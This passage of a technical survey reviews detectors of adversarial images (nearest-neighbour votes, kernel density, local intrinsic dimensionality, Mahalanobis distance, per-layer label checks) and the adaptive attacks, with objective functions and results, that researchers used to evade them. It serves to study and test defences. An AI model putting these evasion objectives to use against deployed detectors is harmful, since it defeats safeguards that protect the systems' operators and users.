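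Raghuram and colleagues built a third version of the attack to test their own neighbour-counting detector. They replaced the step function with a bell-shaped function of distance and added up the resulting soft counts over all layers. The attack minimises the logarithm of the true class's count minus the logarithm of the target class's count, plus a penalty on the size of the change to the input. Their attacker knows the classifier completely but may not know the detector's threshold or which layers it uses.

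### A single layer, and a search of the web

Two related defences also rely on neighbours in hidden layers. Sitawarin and Wagner proposed one of them in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), which kept the vote at one late layer and dropped the others. They measured robustness as the mean ℓ2 change needed to fool the classifier, using their sigmoid attack with the sigmoid removed.

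On CIFAR-10, adding the neighbour vote to an adversarially trained network raised this figure from 1.24 to 2.30, while accuracy on clean images fell by only one point, to 79.5%. Adding it to an ordinary network lowered the figure from 0.21 to 0.14. The vote therefore helped on CIFAR-10 only when the underlying representations were already robust.

Sitawarin and Wagner's gradient-based attack can make a model look more robust than it is. One of their MNIST models, adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes, seemed very robust until they tried a much slower attack that uses only the output labels. The slower attack found changes averaging about 2.0, far smaller than those the gradient-based attack had found. They suspected that the gradient-based attack had failed on this model.

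The other defence works on a much larger scale. In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) reasoned that no camera would have produced an altered image, and that classifying the real photographs nearest to it would be safer. Their system uses the hidden features of a ResNet-50 network to find the 50 nearest images in a database of up to 50 billion, then averages the network's predictions for those images. Like deep k-nearest neighbours, it replaces the label, but it has no credibility score.

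On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a PGD attack with an ℓ2 change of 6% of the image's own norm cut the undefended network's accuracy from 76.1% to 3.8%. When the defence searched a database of a billion photographs whose hashtags matched the ImageNet classes, accuracy was 68.1% on clean images and 46.2% under the same attack. When it searched only the 1.3 million ImageNet training images, accuracy was 47.1% on clean images and 28.6% under attack. Much of the benefit therefore came from the size of the database.

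These attacks took no account of the nearest-neighbour search. Dubey and colleagues then wrote one that pushes the image's features away from those of its neighbours. The defence remained effective when the attacker's images overlapped little with the defender's, but accuracy fell quickly as the overlap grew, and robustness was limited when both had the same database. They accept that relying on the attacker not having the database is security through obscurity, but argue that the same set of hundreds of millions of images would be hard for an attacker to obtain.

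### The 2020 attack

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, returned to the problem with an attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label. Its objective for deep k-nearest neighbours is

minimise Σ_λ Σ_i max{w_i(‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(x′)‖² − η_λ²) + Δ, 0} + c‖x′ − x‖².

The last term penalises large changes, and the attacker adjusts c by trial and error. ReLU, the function max{u, 0}, replaces the sigmoid. A guide of the wrong class adds nothing to the sum if it is safely inside the threshold, and outside it adds more the further away it is, whereas under the sigmoid a very distant guide has almost no influence. The small constant Δ prevents ties by requiring each guide to be slightly past the threshold.

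The 2019 attack kept its thresholds and guides fixed as it changed the image, so they became less and less accurate. The new attack recomputes both every few steps (every 20 in the tests on plain nearest-neighbour classifiers). It also takes half of its guides from the true class, so it pushes the image away from its old neighbours as well as towards new ones.

The starting point also matters, because the network gives the objective many local optima where an attack can get stuck. The attacker therefore starts from the original image and from several nearby training images of other classes. Those training images already have a wrong label, so the attack moves them towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The attacker keeps the successful image that differs least from the original.

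For plain nearest-neighbour classifiers on raw pixels, Sitawarin and Wagner could compare the attack's changes with the smallest change that fools the classifier. With k = 1 and 2,000 images of 3s and 5s, an exact cell-by-cell search took about 30 hours and found a mean minimum change of 2.48. The 2020 attack took five minutes and averaged 2.75, 11% above the minimum, while the 2019 attack averaged 3.43, 39% above it. With k = 5, only an approximate cell search is practical. It took 44 hours and averaged 3.25, while the 2020 attack took five minutes and averaged 3.09.

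They then attacked the neighbour-based defences on MNIST, using the first 100 test images that each defence labelled correctly. A model is harder to fool if the mean change to the images is larger. The figures for the two networks without a neighbour search come from the CW attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean ℓ2 change, 2019 attack | Mean ℓ2 change, 2020 attack or CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 98.8% | – | 1.40 |
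| Adversarially trained network | 96.5% | – | 2.83 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| The same, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single layer | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| The same, adversarially trained | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues, rebuilt | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| The same, adversarially trained | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 |
| Neighbours of raw pixels, k = 5 | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |

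Deep k-nearest neighbours increases the change needed to fool a plain network by about a quarter, while adversarial training alone doubles it. Adding the neighbour vote to an adversarially trained network lowers the change needed from 2.83 to 2.46 but raises clean accuracy by 1.3 points. A defender who cares mainly about robustness would do better to use adversarial training without the vote.

The measured robustness of the rebuilt version of Dubey and colleagues' scheme depended heavily on the attack. It seemed 44% harder to fool than the plain network under the 2019 attack, but was 10% easier to fool under the 2020 attack. The single-layer model with adversarial training also looked slightly better than adversarial training alone under the 2019 attack, at 2.93, but fell to 2.30 under the 2020 attack.

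All these figures are upper limits on the smallest change that would work, and a better attack could lower any of them. The figures for the neighbour-based models could probably fall further, since the attack on those models has to use a surrogate. For deep k-nearest neighbours, the attack also chose its guides using only the first layer. Each model was tested on 100 images, so the smaller gaps in the table may be partly due to chance.

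### Reaching high credibility

The smallest change that alters a label usually leaves credibility very low, so the figure of 1.75 describes an attacker whose images a threshold would often catch. Sitawarin and Wagner tried to do better by keeping an altered image only if enough of its neighbours came from the wrong class:

| Share of neighbours from the wrong class | Credibility | Mean ℓ2 change |
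|---|---|---|
| Enough to change the label | Very low | 1.75 |
| About 98% or more | At least 0.275 | 3.39 |
| All | 1 | 4.03 |

A change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.75 is about as large as turning three pixels from black to white, and one with a norm of 4.03 is about as large as turning sixteen. Sitawarin and Wagner found that the larger changes were clearly visible and contained features of the wrong digit. They concluded that credibility is potentially a good way to filter out ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, but said that a better attack might prove them wrong.

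This is the best evidence in the method's favour, and it partly supports Papernot and McDaniel's claim that a convincing attack has to alter what the picture shows. But a defender cannot demand near-full credibility, because even a threshold of 0.275 could reject more than a quarter of ordinary images. Sitawarin and Wagner did not measure the smaller change an attacker would need at a lower threshold. They also changed only the rule for keeping an image, not the objective. Their result applies to ℓ2 changes, while the images that got past a threshold of 0.1 in 2019 had ℓ∞ budgets.

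### Larger datasets and newer models

Sitawarin and Wagner ran both attacks on deep k-nearest neighbours only on MNIST, with a four-layer network. In 2019 they left ImageNet, deeper networks and the choice of layers for later work. The single-layer defence's result of 2.30 on CIFAR-10 still comes from the older attack. Sitawarin and Wagner also rebuilt Dubey and colleagues' scheme, using MNIST's training images in place of a web-scale database. They think their attack is stronger than the ones Dubey and colleagues used, but do not conclude that the scheme would fail on ImageNet.

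No one appears to have published a defence-aware test of deep k-nearest neighbours on a large model in 2025 or 2026. Recent detectors for such models tend to learn from examples of attacks instead of searching for neighbours. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) trained small classifiers on several layers of CLIP, a model that labels photographs by matching them to text. On ImageNet, their detector caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks with 27 false alarms in 100,000 ordinary images, a far lower false-alarm rate than anyone has reported for credibility. All their attacks targeted only CLIP, so the result gives little evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who also targets it. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers three CLIP-type models and includes a test with an attacker who knows the detector.

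Neighbour searches have also been used to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. *SALLIE* (2026) studies jailbreak detection in models that handle text and images, and one of its baselines is a K-nearest-neighbour detector that works on the model's hidden states.

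## Distance from the predicted class in representation space

Deep k-nearest neighbours counts the labels of an input's neighbours, so its score changes in whole steps. Three other detectors from 2017 and 2018 give an input's representation a continuous score. One measures how densely training examples surround the representation, another measures how the distances to its neighbours are spread, and the third measures how far it lies from a class average. A continuous score can separate inputs that would tie on label counts, but an attacker may also be able to follow its gradient.

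### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that the images of each class fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images. An attack changes the network's label without changing what the picture shows, so they also assume that it moves the image out of these regions. For example, a 4 that the network now labels 9 should be outside the region of 4s and closer to the 9s than before, but not inside their region.

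To check whether it has arrived, they measure how densely the training 9s surround it at the last hidden layer, where they expect the classes to have simpler shapes than in pixel space. If φ(x) is the representation of x at that layer, the score is

K(x) = Σ_i exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²),

where the sum runs over the training images x_i of the predicted class. A training image at the same point as x adds 1 to the score, one at a distance of σ adds 0.37, and one at 2σ adds only 0.02. The detector rejects inputs with a low total.

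The defender has to choose the bandwidth, σ. If it is too small, ordinary inputs that fall between training images score badly. If it is too large, the estimate for the class becomes so smooth that most inputs get similar scores.

In a small test on MNIST, Feinman and colleagues tracked the score through each step of a BIM attack. The image's density among the true class fell while its density among the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the label changed. They also expected the score to miss adversarial images that land very close to the wrong class's region, or where two classes almost touch, because their density would look normal.

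For those cases they added a second score, dropout uncertainty. The defender runs the network 50 times on the same image, switching off a random selection of neurons each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. Their main results are for a logistic regression on both scores, which had AUCs of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN over all their attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested density alone on CIFAR-10 and got an AUC of 0.65 against FGSM, 0.91 against CW and 0.99 against a long run of BIM.

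### The 2017 study of ten detectors

Kernel density was one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017. The detectors came from the first seven papers to propose ways of detecting adversarial examples, and Carlini and Wagner rebuilt most of them because few of the papers came with code. Three of the detectors were second networks trained to recognise attacks. Three used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Two used other statistical tests, including kernel density, and two checked whether the label stayed the same after random changes to the network or a slight blurring of the image.

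Carlini and Wagner tested each detector using the CW attack, aimed at a chosen wrong label, with up to three kinds of attacker: one who didn't know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who had to build a copy of it from separate data. They ran the last test only where it could be informative, since an attacker who can succeed without knowing about the detector doesn't need a copy.

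Against an attacker who didn't take them into account, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed. None withstood an attacker with full knowledge of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two added a useful amount only on simple datasets.

One of the failed detectors, based on principal components, separated real from adversarial digits very well on MNIST because of a quirk in the dataset. The border pixels of MNIST images are almost always exactly zero, and the attack had changed them slightly. The method found no difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

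### Kernel density under attack

On CIFAR-10, kernel density failed even against the oblivious attack. Carlini and Wagner found that the adversarial version of a test image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, so a detector that rejects low densities would usually reject the original before the adversarial version.

Feinman and colleagues had found almost the reverse, with density falling for 92% of their CW images on CIFAR-10. The two experiments differed in at least the attack and the network. Feinman and colleagues used a version of CW that limits the number of altered pixels, and its changes had a mean ℓ2 norm of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner's version minimised the ℓ2 norm directly and needed only about 0.17 on an undefended network. Feinman and colleagues tested a plain 12-layer network with 83% accuracy, while Carlini and Wagner tested a ResNet with 92%.

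On MNIST, density did catch the oblivious attack, so Carlini and Wagner wrote an adaptive one. It solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·(ℓ(x′) + max{−log K(x′) − τ, 0}),

where ℓ is the usual CW loss for the wrong label. They set τ to the median of −log K over the training images, so the last term disappears once the altered image has a higher density than half the training set. The attack first finds an ordinary CW image, which the detector usually flags, and then uses it as the starting point for the full problem. Because K is smooth, no surrogate is necessary.

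The attack evaded the detector, but the mean ℓ2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough that people could begin to notice it. To save time, the attack estimated density from 100 random training images. Keeping the training set secret would not have helped the defender, because an attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, did equally well with the same amount of change.

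Dropout uncertainty, the other half of Feinman and colleagues' detector, does not measure distance in representation space, but it was harder to attack. On MNIST, an attack on this score alone succeeded 98% of the time but needed a mean change of 3.68. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed about five times the usual change, though a person still could not see it. Carlini and Wagner call dropout uncertainty the only one of the ten detection methods they tested that they did not break completely.

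### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues argue that density can miss an adversarial image because it doesn't measure the shape of the neighbourhood. They construct an ordinary point and an adversarial point with the same kernel density, mean distance to their neighbours and number of neighbours within a fixed radius. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) still separates them, at about 1.5 for the ordinary point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

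LID measures how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If points are scattered evenly over a plane, doubling the radius of a circle captures four times as many. In three dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball captures eight times as many. The rate of growth therefore reveals the dimension. Around a single point x, with r_i the distance to its i-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ_i ln(r_i / r_k)]⁻¹, with i running from 1 to k.

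If five neighbours lie at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the formula gives an LID of about 1.5. If they lie at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, it gives about 9.2. In a high-dimensional region most of the volume is near the outer edge, so the nearest neighbours tend to be at similar distances.

LID depends only on the ratios of the distances, so an image could lie far from every training example and still have an ordinary score. The formula also doesn't use labels. Ma and colleagues take the neighbours from a random batch of 100 ordinary training images of all classes, with k = 20 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Such a batch holds about ten images of each class, so even an ordinary image must have roughly half its neighbours in other classes. LID therefore tests whether the geometry around an input looks normal, but doesn't check whether the neighbours agree with the predicted label.

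Ma and colleagues expect adversarial images to have a high LID for two reasons. An attack can alter every pixel, so it can push an image out of the thin region of real images in many directions. Once outside, the image has neighbours from the regions of several classes, which together span more dimensions than any one region does.

The detector computes local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer, 26 of them in the CIFAR-10 network, and feeds the scores to a logistic regression. The defender has to train the regression on adversarial images, ordinary images and images with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the scores began to separate adversarial images from the others only in the fully connected layers near the output.

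The AUC against CW was 0.99 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on SVHN, compared with 0.95, 0.91 and 0.87 for density alone. FGSM was harder to detect on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.82. A detector trained only on FGSM still reached 0.93 against CW.

### Attacks with a larger margin

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added the LID at the layer before softmax to the CW objective. The attack failed against the full detector on all 1,000 images from each dataset, and failed at least 95.7% of the time against a version that used only the targeted layer. They concluded that attacking LID directly does not make detection harder.

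*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* instead attributes CW's failures to the optimiser getting stuck, since an attack with no perturbation budget should always succeed eventually. The gradient of LID describes how the score depends on an image's current neighbours, but an image that moves far enough to evade the detector will have different neighbours.

Athalye and colleagues found that a simpler attack was enough, so they did not repair the earlier one. They ignored the detector and generated adversarial examples that the classifier mislabels by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, changes of at most 0.015 per pixel cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the altered images and 98% of unaltered ones, so it was hardly better than rejecting images at random.

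Ma and colleagues ran the CW attack with its margin parameter κ at 0, a weak setting that may also have made deep k-nearest neighbours look more effective than it is. But they proposed LID to study adversarial examples and did not intend the detector as a defence.

A defender might hope to fix the problem by training on attacks with larger margins. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tried this in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They trained a separate detector for each value of κ and tested it on CW images with the same κ, then trained one detector on a mixture of all five values. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

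| Margin κ | AUC, trained on the same κ | Attacks caught, trained on the same κ | Attacks caught, trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 43% | 43% |
| 30 | 0.83 | 43% | 44% |
| 40 | 0.83 | 40% | 42% |

Even a detector trained on the right attack missed more than half of the images with a large margin. Using the mixture made detection worse at low margins and hardly improved it at high ones. An AUC of 0.83 shows that LID still carries some information about these attacks, so training on the wrong examples may explain part of the near-total failure against Athalye and colleagues' attack. Lu and colleagues give no false positive rates, so it is hard to say how useful a 40% detection rate would be.

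They also took adversarial examples made on one network and tried them on another. When the examples came from EAD, an attack that favours changing fewer pixels, with κ set to 40, the MNIST detector caught 31% of them. The network correctly labelled fewer than 1% of the rest, so about two thirds of all the attempts passed the detector with a wrong label.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replace the stored training images with a summary of each class. The defender computes the mean representation μ_c of every class c, along with one covariance matrix Σ that all the classes share. The covariance records how much the representations vary around their class mean in each direction, and how the activations vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to class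 c is

d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) is the input's representation.

Take a layer with two neurons that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that lies 2 units from the class mean along the first direction and 1 unit along the second has a squared distance of

2²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 1 + 4 = 5.

The smaller offset contributes four times as much to the squared Mahalanobis distance as the larger one. Ordinary examples have a standard deviation of 2 in the first direction, so an offset of 2 is unremarkable. In the second direction their standard deviation is only 0.5, so an offset of 1 is two standard deviations. The squared Mahalanobis distance and the squared Euclidean distance (2² + 1²) are both 5 here. If the offsets were swapped to 1 and 2, the squared Euclidean distance would still be 5, but the squared Mahalanobis distance would rise to 16.25.

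Lee and colleagues justify the method by showing that if the representations of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds have the same covariance, then the probability of each class given a representation has the softmax form. This argument does not prove that a trained network's classes are Gaussian. As a check, they labelled test images by the nearest class mean, which was about as accurate as the network's own output.

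Their score uses the distance to the closest class, which may not be the predicted class. In layers near the output, the two are usually the same for ordinary images. But if an altered 4 still lay among the 4s at some layer while the network labelled it 9, its distance to the closest class would be small and the score would not reveal the mismatch. A defender who wants to check closeness to the predicted class can measure the distance to that class's mean instead.

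The full detector adds two steps. Before measuring the distance at a layer, it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the image closer to its nearest class. In experiments, this widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The detector then combines the scores from several layers in a weighted sum. A logistic regression learns the weights from examples of attacks, so it can give a weight near zero to a layer that does not help.

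### The three scores compared

Lee and colleagues compared the three approaches under oblivious attacks. The density detector in their comparison also uses the network's highest output probability. DeepFool is an attack that looks for a very small change across the nearest class boundary. The table gives AUCs for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, first with detectors trained on the attack in question and then with detectors trained only on FGSM:

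| Trained on | Detector | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same attack | Density | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| | LID | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| | Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| FGSM only | Density | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| | LID | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Mahalanobis distance did best in every column. The density detector scored 0.56 against CW, which fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that density did not work on their ResNet. Ma and colleagues had measured 0.91 on a plainer network. LID also did worse here than in its original tests, scoring 0.82 against CW instead of 0.99. How well a score detects attacks evidently depends a good deal on the classifier.

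The 0.16 is far below chance, possibly because BIM images lie deep inside the wrong class and the network classifies them with high confidence. A detector that learned from FGSM images to flag low density and low confidence would then rate BIM images as more normal than real photographs.

None of these attacks took the detector into account. Mahalanobis distance is easy to add to an attack because it is a smooth function of the representation and depends only on a few stored averages. A detector based on simple distance to the class average missed Vashagh and Razavi-Far's adaptive attack every time, which already suggested that Mahalanobis detectors would be seriously vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

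### Large changes that keep the correct label

Borji (2026) tested Mahalanobis detectors in more detail in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, published in July, but on images that differ from the usual kind. They look completely different from the originals, often like coloured noise, yet the network still gives them the correct label. For an image x with label y, the attack looks for an x′ that satisfies

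‖x′ − x‖ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y,

where f(x′) is here the network's label. The budget has become a minimum. Each step lowers the loss for the correct label, and whenever the image drifts back too close to the original, the attack pushes it out again.

Many of Borji's tests on CIFAR-10 use changes with an ℓ2 norm of about 12, which is like changing every colour value by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary budget of 8/255 per value allows an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.7. Five people in a pilot recognised 85% of the original images but only 9% of those with a change of 12, for which they chose "cannot tell" 78% of the time. The network, a ResNet-18, labelled all of them correctly with a confidence of about 1.

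These images are a useful test because their labels are correct, so a check for wrong labels alone can't detect them. Two detectors that use the network's output flagged none of them, but their representations at the last hidden layer were abnormal enough for a Mahalanobis detector to flag them all. Its threshold was set to reject 5% of ordinary images, and it also flagged 98% of ordinary PGD adversarial examples.

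### The adaptive attack

Borji then added the detector's distance d to the attack:

minimise L(x′, y) + λ·d(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ ε.

With λ = 0, the detector flagged every image. With λ = 0.001 it flagged none, and the network still gave every image the correct label. The change stayed at about 12. Larger values of λ were unnecessary and eventually reduced the attack's success rate, which fell to 77% at λ = 0.05. A second detector, which Borji fitted to different images and did not give to the attacker, also flagged none. The attacker needed to know the kind of detector, but not its parameters.

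To see whether this was peculiar to one detector, Borji tried four. Two measured Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer, one with a covariance shared by all classes and the other with a separate covariance for each. Another measured Mahalanobis distance at an earlier layer, called layer 3. The last used cosine similarity to the nearest training examples. The table shows the share of images that each one flagged:

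| Images | Shared covariance | Per-class covariance | Layer 3 | Cosine neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Altered, detectors ignored | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Altered, attacking the shared-covariance detector | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Altered, attacking the last hidden layer and layer 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack on the shared-covariance detector also defeated the per-class detector, which uses the same layer. The detector at layer 3 still caught 22% of adversarial examples until the attacker targeted that layer too. Checking several layers therefore means the attacker has to do more, though in this case adding a second term to the attack objective was enough.

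The cosine-neighbour detector flagged no altered images even when the attack ignored it, so the adaptive attack had no detection to evade. Borji explains that the altered images kept a high cosine similarity to the training examples. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a representation, and the Mahalanobis detectors may have caught altered images partly because that length was unusual.

The shared-covariance detector was also weaker from the start on a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It caught only 43% of the altered images before any adaptation, and none with λ = 0.001. Adversarial training did not prevent this on a ResNet-18, where detection fell from 100% to zero at the same λ and the attack always succeeded.

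Borji did not run the adaptive attack on ordinary adversarial examples, where the attacker's task is harder. Borji's attacker can make enormous changes and only has to bring the representation back towards the image's own class, while an attacker who wants a wrong label has to reach a different class using only small changes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found evidence that distance checks also fail in this harder case, but they tested a simple class-average detector, not all the variants in the table.

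### The calibration trap

The detector with a separate covariance for each class had a false positive rate of 77% on new, ordinary images, instead of the intended 5%, because Borji had set its threshold using the same images that had supplied its means and covariances. The detector also flagged 100% of the adaptive attack's images at every value of λ, but this is weak evidence that it resisted the attack, since it flagged most ordinary images too.

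A covariance matrix fits the accidental quirks of the images used to estimate it, so those images appear closer to the class mean than new ones do. For example, suppose a class's representations follow a Gaussian with 512 dimensions, and a defender estimates the mean and covariance from 5,000 images. The squared distances of those images average exactly 512, and 95% of them fall below about 563. New images from the same class average about 571, so a threshold at 563 would reject more than half of these clean images.

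A shared covariance reduces this problem considerably because it is estimated from the images of every class, while the per-class detector has to estimate ten covariances, each from a tenth of the images. With 50,000 images and a shared covariance, the average for new images would be about 517, and a threshold set in the same way would reject roughly 7% of them.

The fix is to set the threshold on separate images, as Papernot and McDaniel did with their calibration set. When Borji did this, the per-class detector's false positive rate fell to 4%, and its detection rate against the adaptive attack fell from 100% to zero.

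## Reading a class label from every layer

Deep k-nearest neighbours adds up the neighbours' labels from all the layers, ignoring the order of the layers. Other defences keep a separate label for each layer and examine how the labels change across layers.

### Scoring a sequence of labels

Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, expected an altered image to resemble its true class in the first layers, because it still looks like that class. They expected it to resemble the attacker's class in the last layers, so its label has to change somewhere in between. Ordinary images change label too, but mostly in the early layers, before the network has separated the classes.

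To build the detector, the defender runs a set of ordinary images through the trained network and compresses each layer's activations to at most 100 numbers with principal component analysis. A new image gets a label at each layer from its five nearest neighbours among these images. The defender then estimates p_i, the share of ordinary images whose label at layer i differs from their label at the layer before. The score of an image x is

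LL(x) = Σ_i ln q_i,

where q_i is p_i if the image's label changes at layer i and 1 − p_i if it does not. This is the logarithm of the probability of that pattern of changes, on the simplifying assumption that changes at different layers are independent. The detector rejects images that score below a cutoff.

The table covers an invented network with five layers. The first row gives the probability that an ordinary image changes label at each step, and the other rows give the scores of three sequences.

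| | Layers 1–2 | Layers 2–3 | Layers 3–4 | Layers 4–5 | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a change | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | – | – |
| cat-cat-cat-cat-cat | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.527 | −0.64 |
| cat-cat-dog-truck-truck | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.007 | −4.97 |
| cat-truck-truck-truck-truck | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.226 | −1.49 |

The sequence that ends in "truck" after two changes is 76 times less likely than the steady one, and a cutoff of −3 would reject it. The sequence in the last row would pass, although it could equally well come from an altered image of a cat. One early change is normal, and the score ignores which labels are involved, so a change from cat to truck lowers the score no more than a change from cat to dog.

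### What Katzir and Elovici measured

They tested a six-layer network on MNIST and a 34-layer version of VGG16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The only attack was CW, which targeted a random wrong class and fooled both networks every time. The detector had an AUC of 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 figure rose to 0.95 when they left out images that the network got wrong without an attack. These made up 6.3% of all the images but 30–40% of the false alarms, and their labels changed often in the last ten layers, much as those of adversarial images do. A detector in use can't leave them out, so 0.92 is the fairer figure, although a false alarm does less harm if the label was wrong anyway.

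Both figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The procedure estimates the chance of a change from the same images that serve as neighbours. Each of those images is its own nearest neighbour, so one of its five votes always goes to its true label, and its sequence will look steadier than a new image's. The attacks were also mild, with a margin κ of 0 on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. Detectors based on local intrinsic dimensionality did much worse at margins of 10 or more.

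Katzir and Elovici chose nearest neighbours partly because the vote has no useful gradient, a property they considered necessary for any defence. They did not try an attack aimed at the detector. The following year, Sitawarin and Wagner published a smooth substitute for a neighbour vote, which removes much of that protection. As the last row of the table shows, an attacker needs to make the altered image take on the wrong label in an early layer and keep it in later layers.

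### Growing support for the final label

The false alarms on misclassified images suggest that the same signal could also catch a network's ordinary mistakes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) designed *DISSECTOR* mainly for this purpose. They reasoned that a network should grow steadily more confident as it processes an input it can handle, but should make confused guesses along the way if the input is beyond its abilities.

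Dissector attaches small classifiers, called sub-models, to inner layers and trains them to output class probabilities. It then measures how well these probabilities support the network's final label, giving the layers weights that grow linearly, logarithmically or exponentially.

A simplified five-layer example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose support for "truck" is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for a real image of a truck, and 0.05, 0.05, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 for an altered image of a cat. With weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the weighted average is 0.80 for the truck and 0.57 for the cat. If the weights double at each layer instead, the averages are 0.88 and 0.73. Heavier weights on the late layers narrow the gap because those are the layers the attack has changed.

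Wang and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.89 for inputs beyond a model's abilities and 0.998 for adversarial inputs. The check added 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds per input. It also raised models' accuracy in use by up to 16% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on ImageNet.

Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2022), who developed a rival tool, reported less favourable results for Dissector in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*. Across three networks and four datasets, it caught 60% of ordinary errors on average, but its false positive rate ranged from under 0.4% on MNIST to 19–24% on CIFAR-100. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, was well below their own tool's on adversarial images from FGSM, PGD and two programs that generate test cases.

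This does not directly contradict the AUC of 0.998, because F1 depends on a threshold and AUC does not. Xiao and colleagues complain that the 2020 paper gives no way to set the threshold, so they chose the value that did best on a validation set. A threshold that works well for ordinary errors may work poorly for attacks.

### Letting the layers outvote the label

The rival tool grew out of SelfChecker, which Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues introduced a year earlier in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021). SelfChecker estimates the density of each class's training examples at every layer, as Feinman and colleagues did at the last hidden layer. It then gives each layer the label of the class with the highest density at the input's activations, and raises an alarm if at least half of the layers it uses disagree with the network's prediction. Some layers give misleading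 labels, so the defender uses a validation set to find the best combination of layers for each predicted class.

In one SelfChecker example, a network labels a handwritten 6 as a 1. Its three convolutional layers give the labels 1, 6 and 6. Two of the three layers give the correct label, so SelfChecker can suggest a replacement label as well as raise an alarm. On ordinary test images, it caught 61% of wrong predictions and raised false alarms on 2% of correct ones.

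The layers' suggestions were less accurate when the test images included adversarial ones, averaging 51%. After an alarm, the 2022 version, SelfChecker++, uses an image generator trained on the classifier's training data to find a synthetic image close to the input, then uses the network's label for that image as the replacement. This raised the average accuracy to 70%. SelfChecker++ detected 70% of adversarial examples on average, but none of the four attack methods was designed to evade it.

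### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines the layers' labels into a single, corrected prediction for every input instead of raising an alarm. Its classifier has three parts.

The network receives several versions of the same image at once, each at a different resolution. For CIFAR images, these are 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels. The defence adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. It then scales all four up to the same size and stacks them, so the network takes twelve colour channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small, constant movements of the human eye. A fine pattern of changes tends to average out in the smallest version, because each of its pixels covers 64 pixels of the original.

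The defence then attaches a linear probe, a classifier with a single layer of weights, to each layer of the network. It trains the probes while keeping the network's own weights fixed, and each probe turns its layer's activations into a score for every class.

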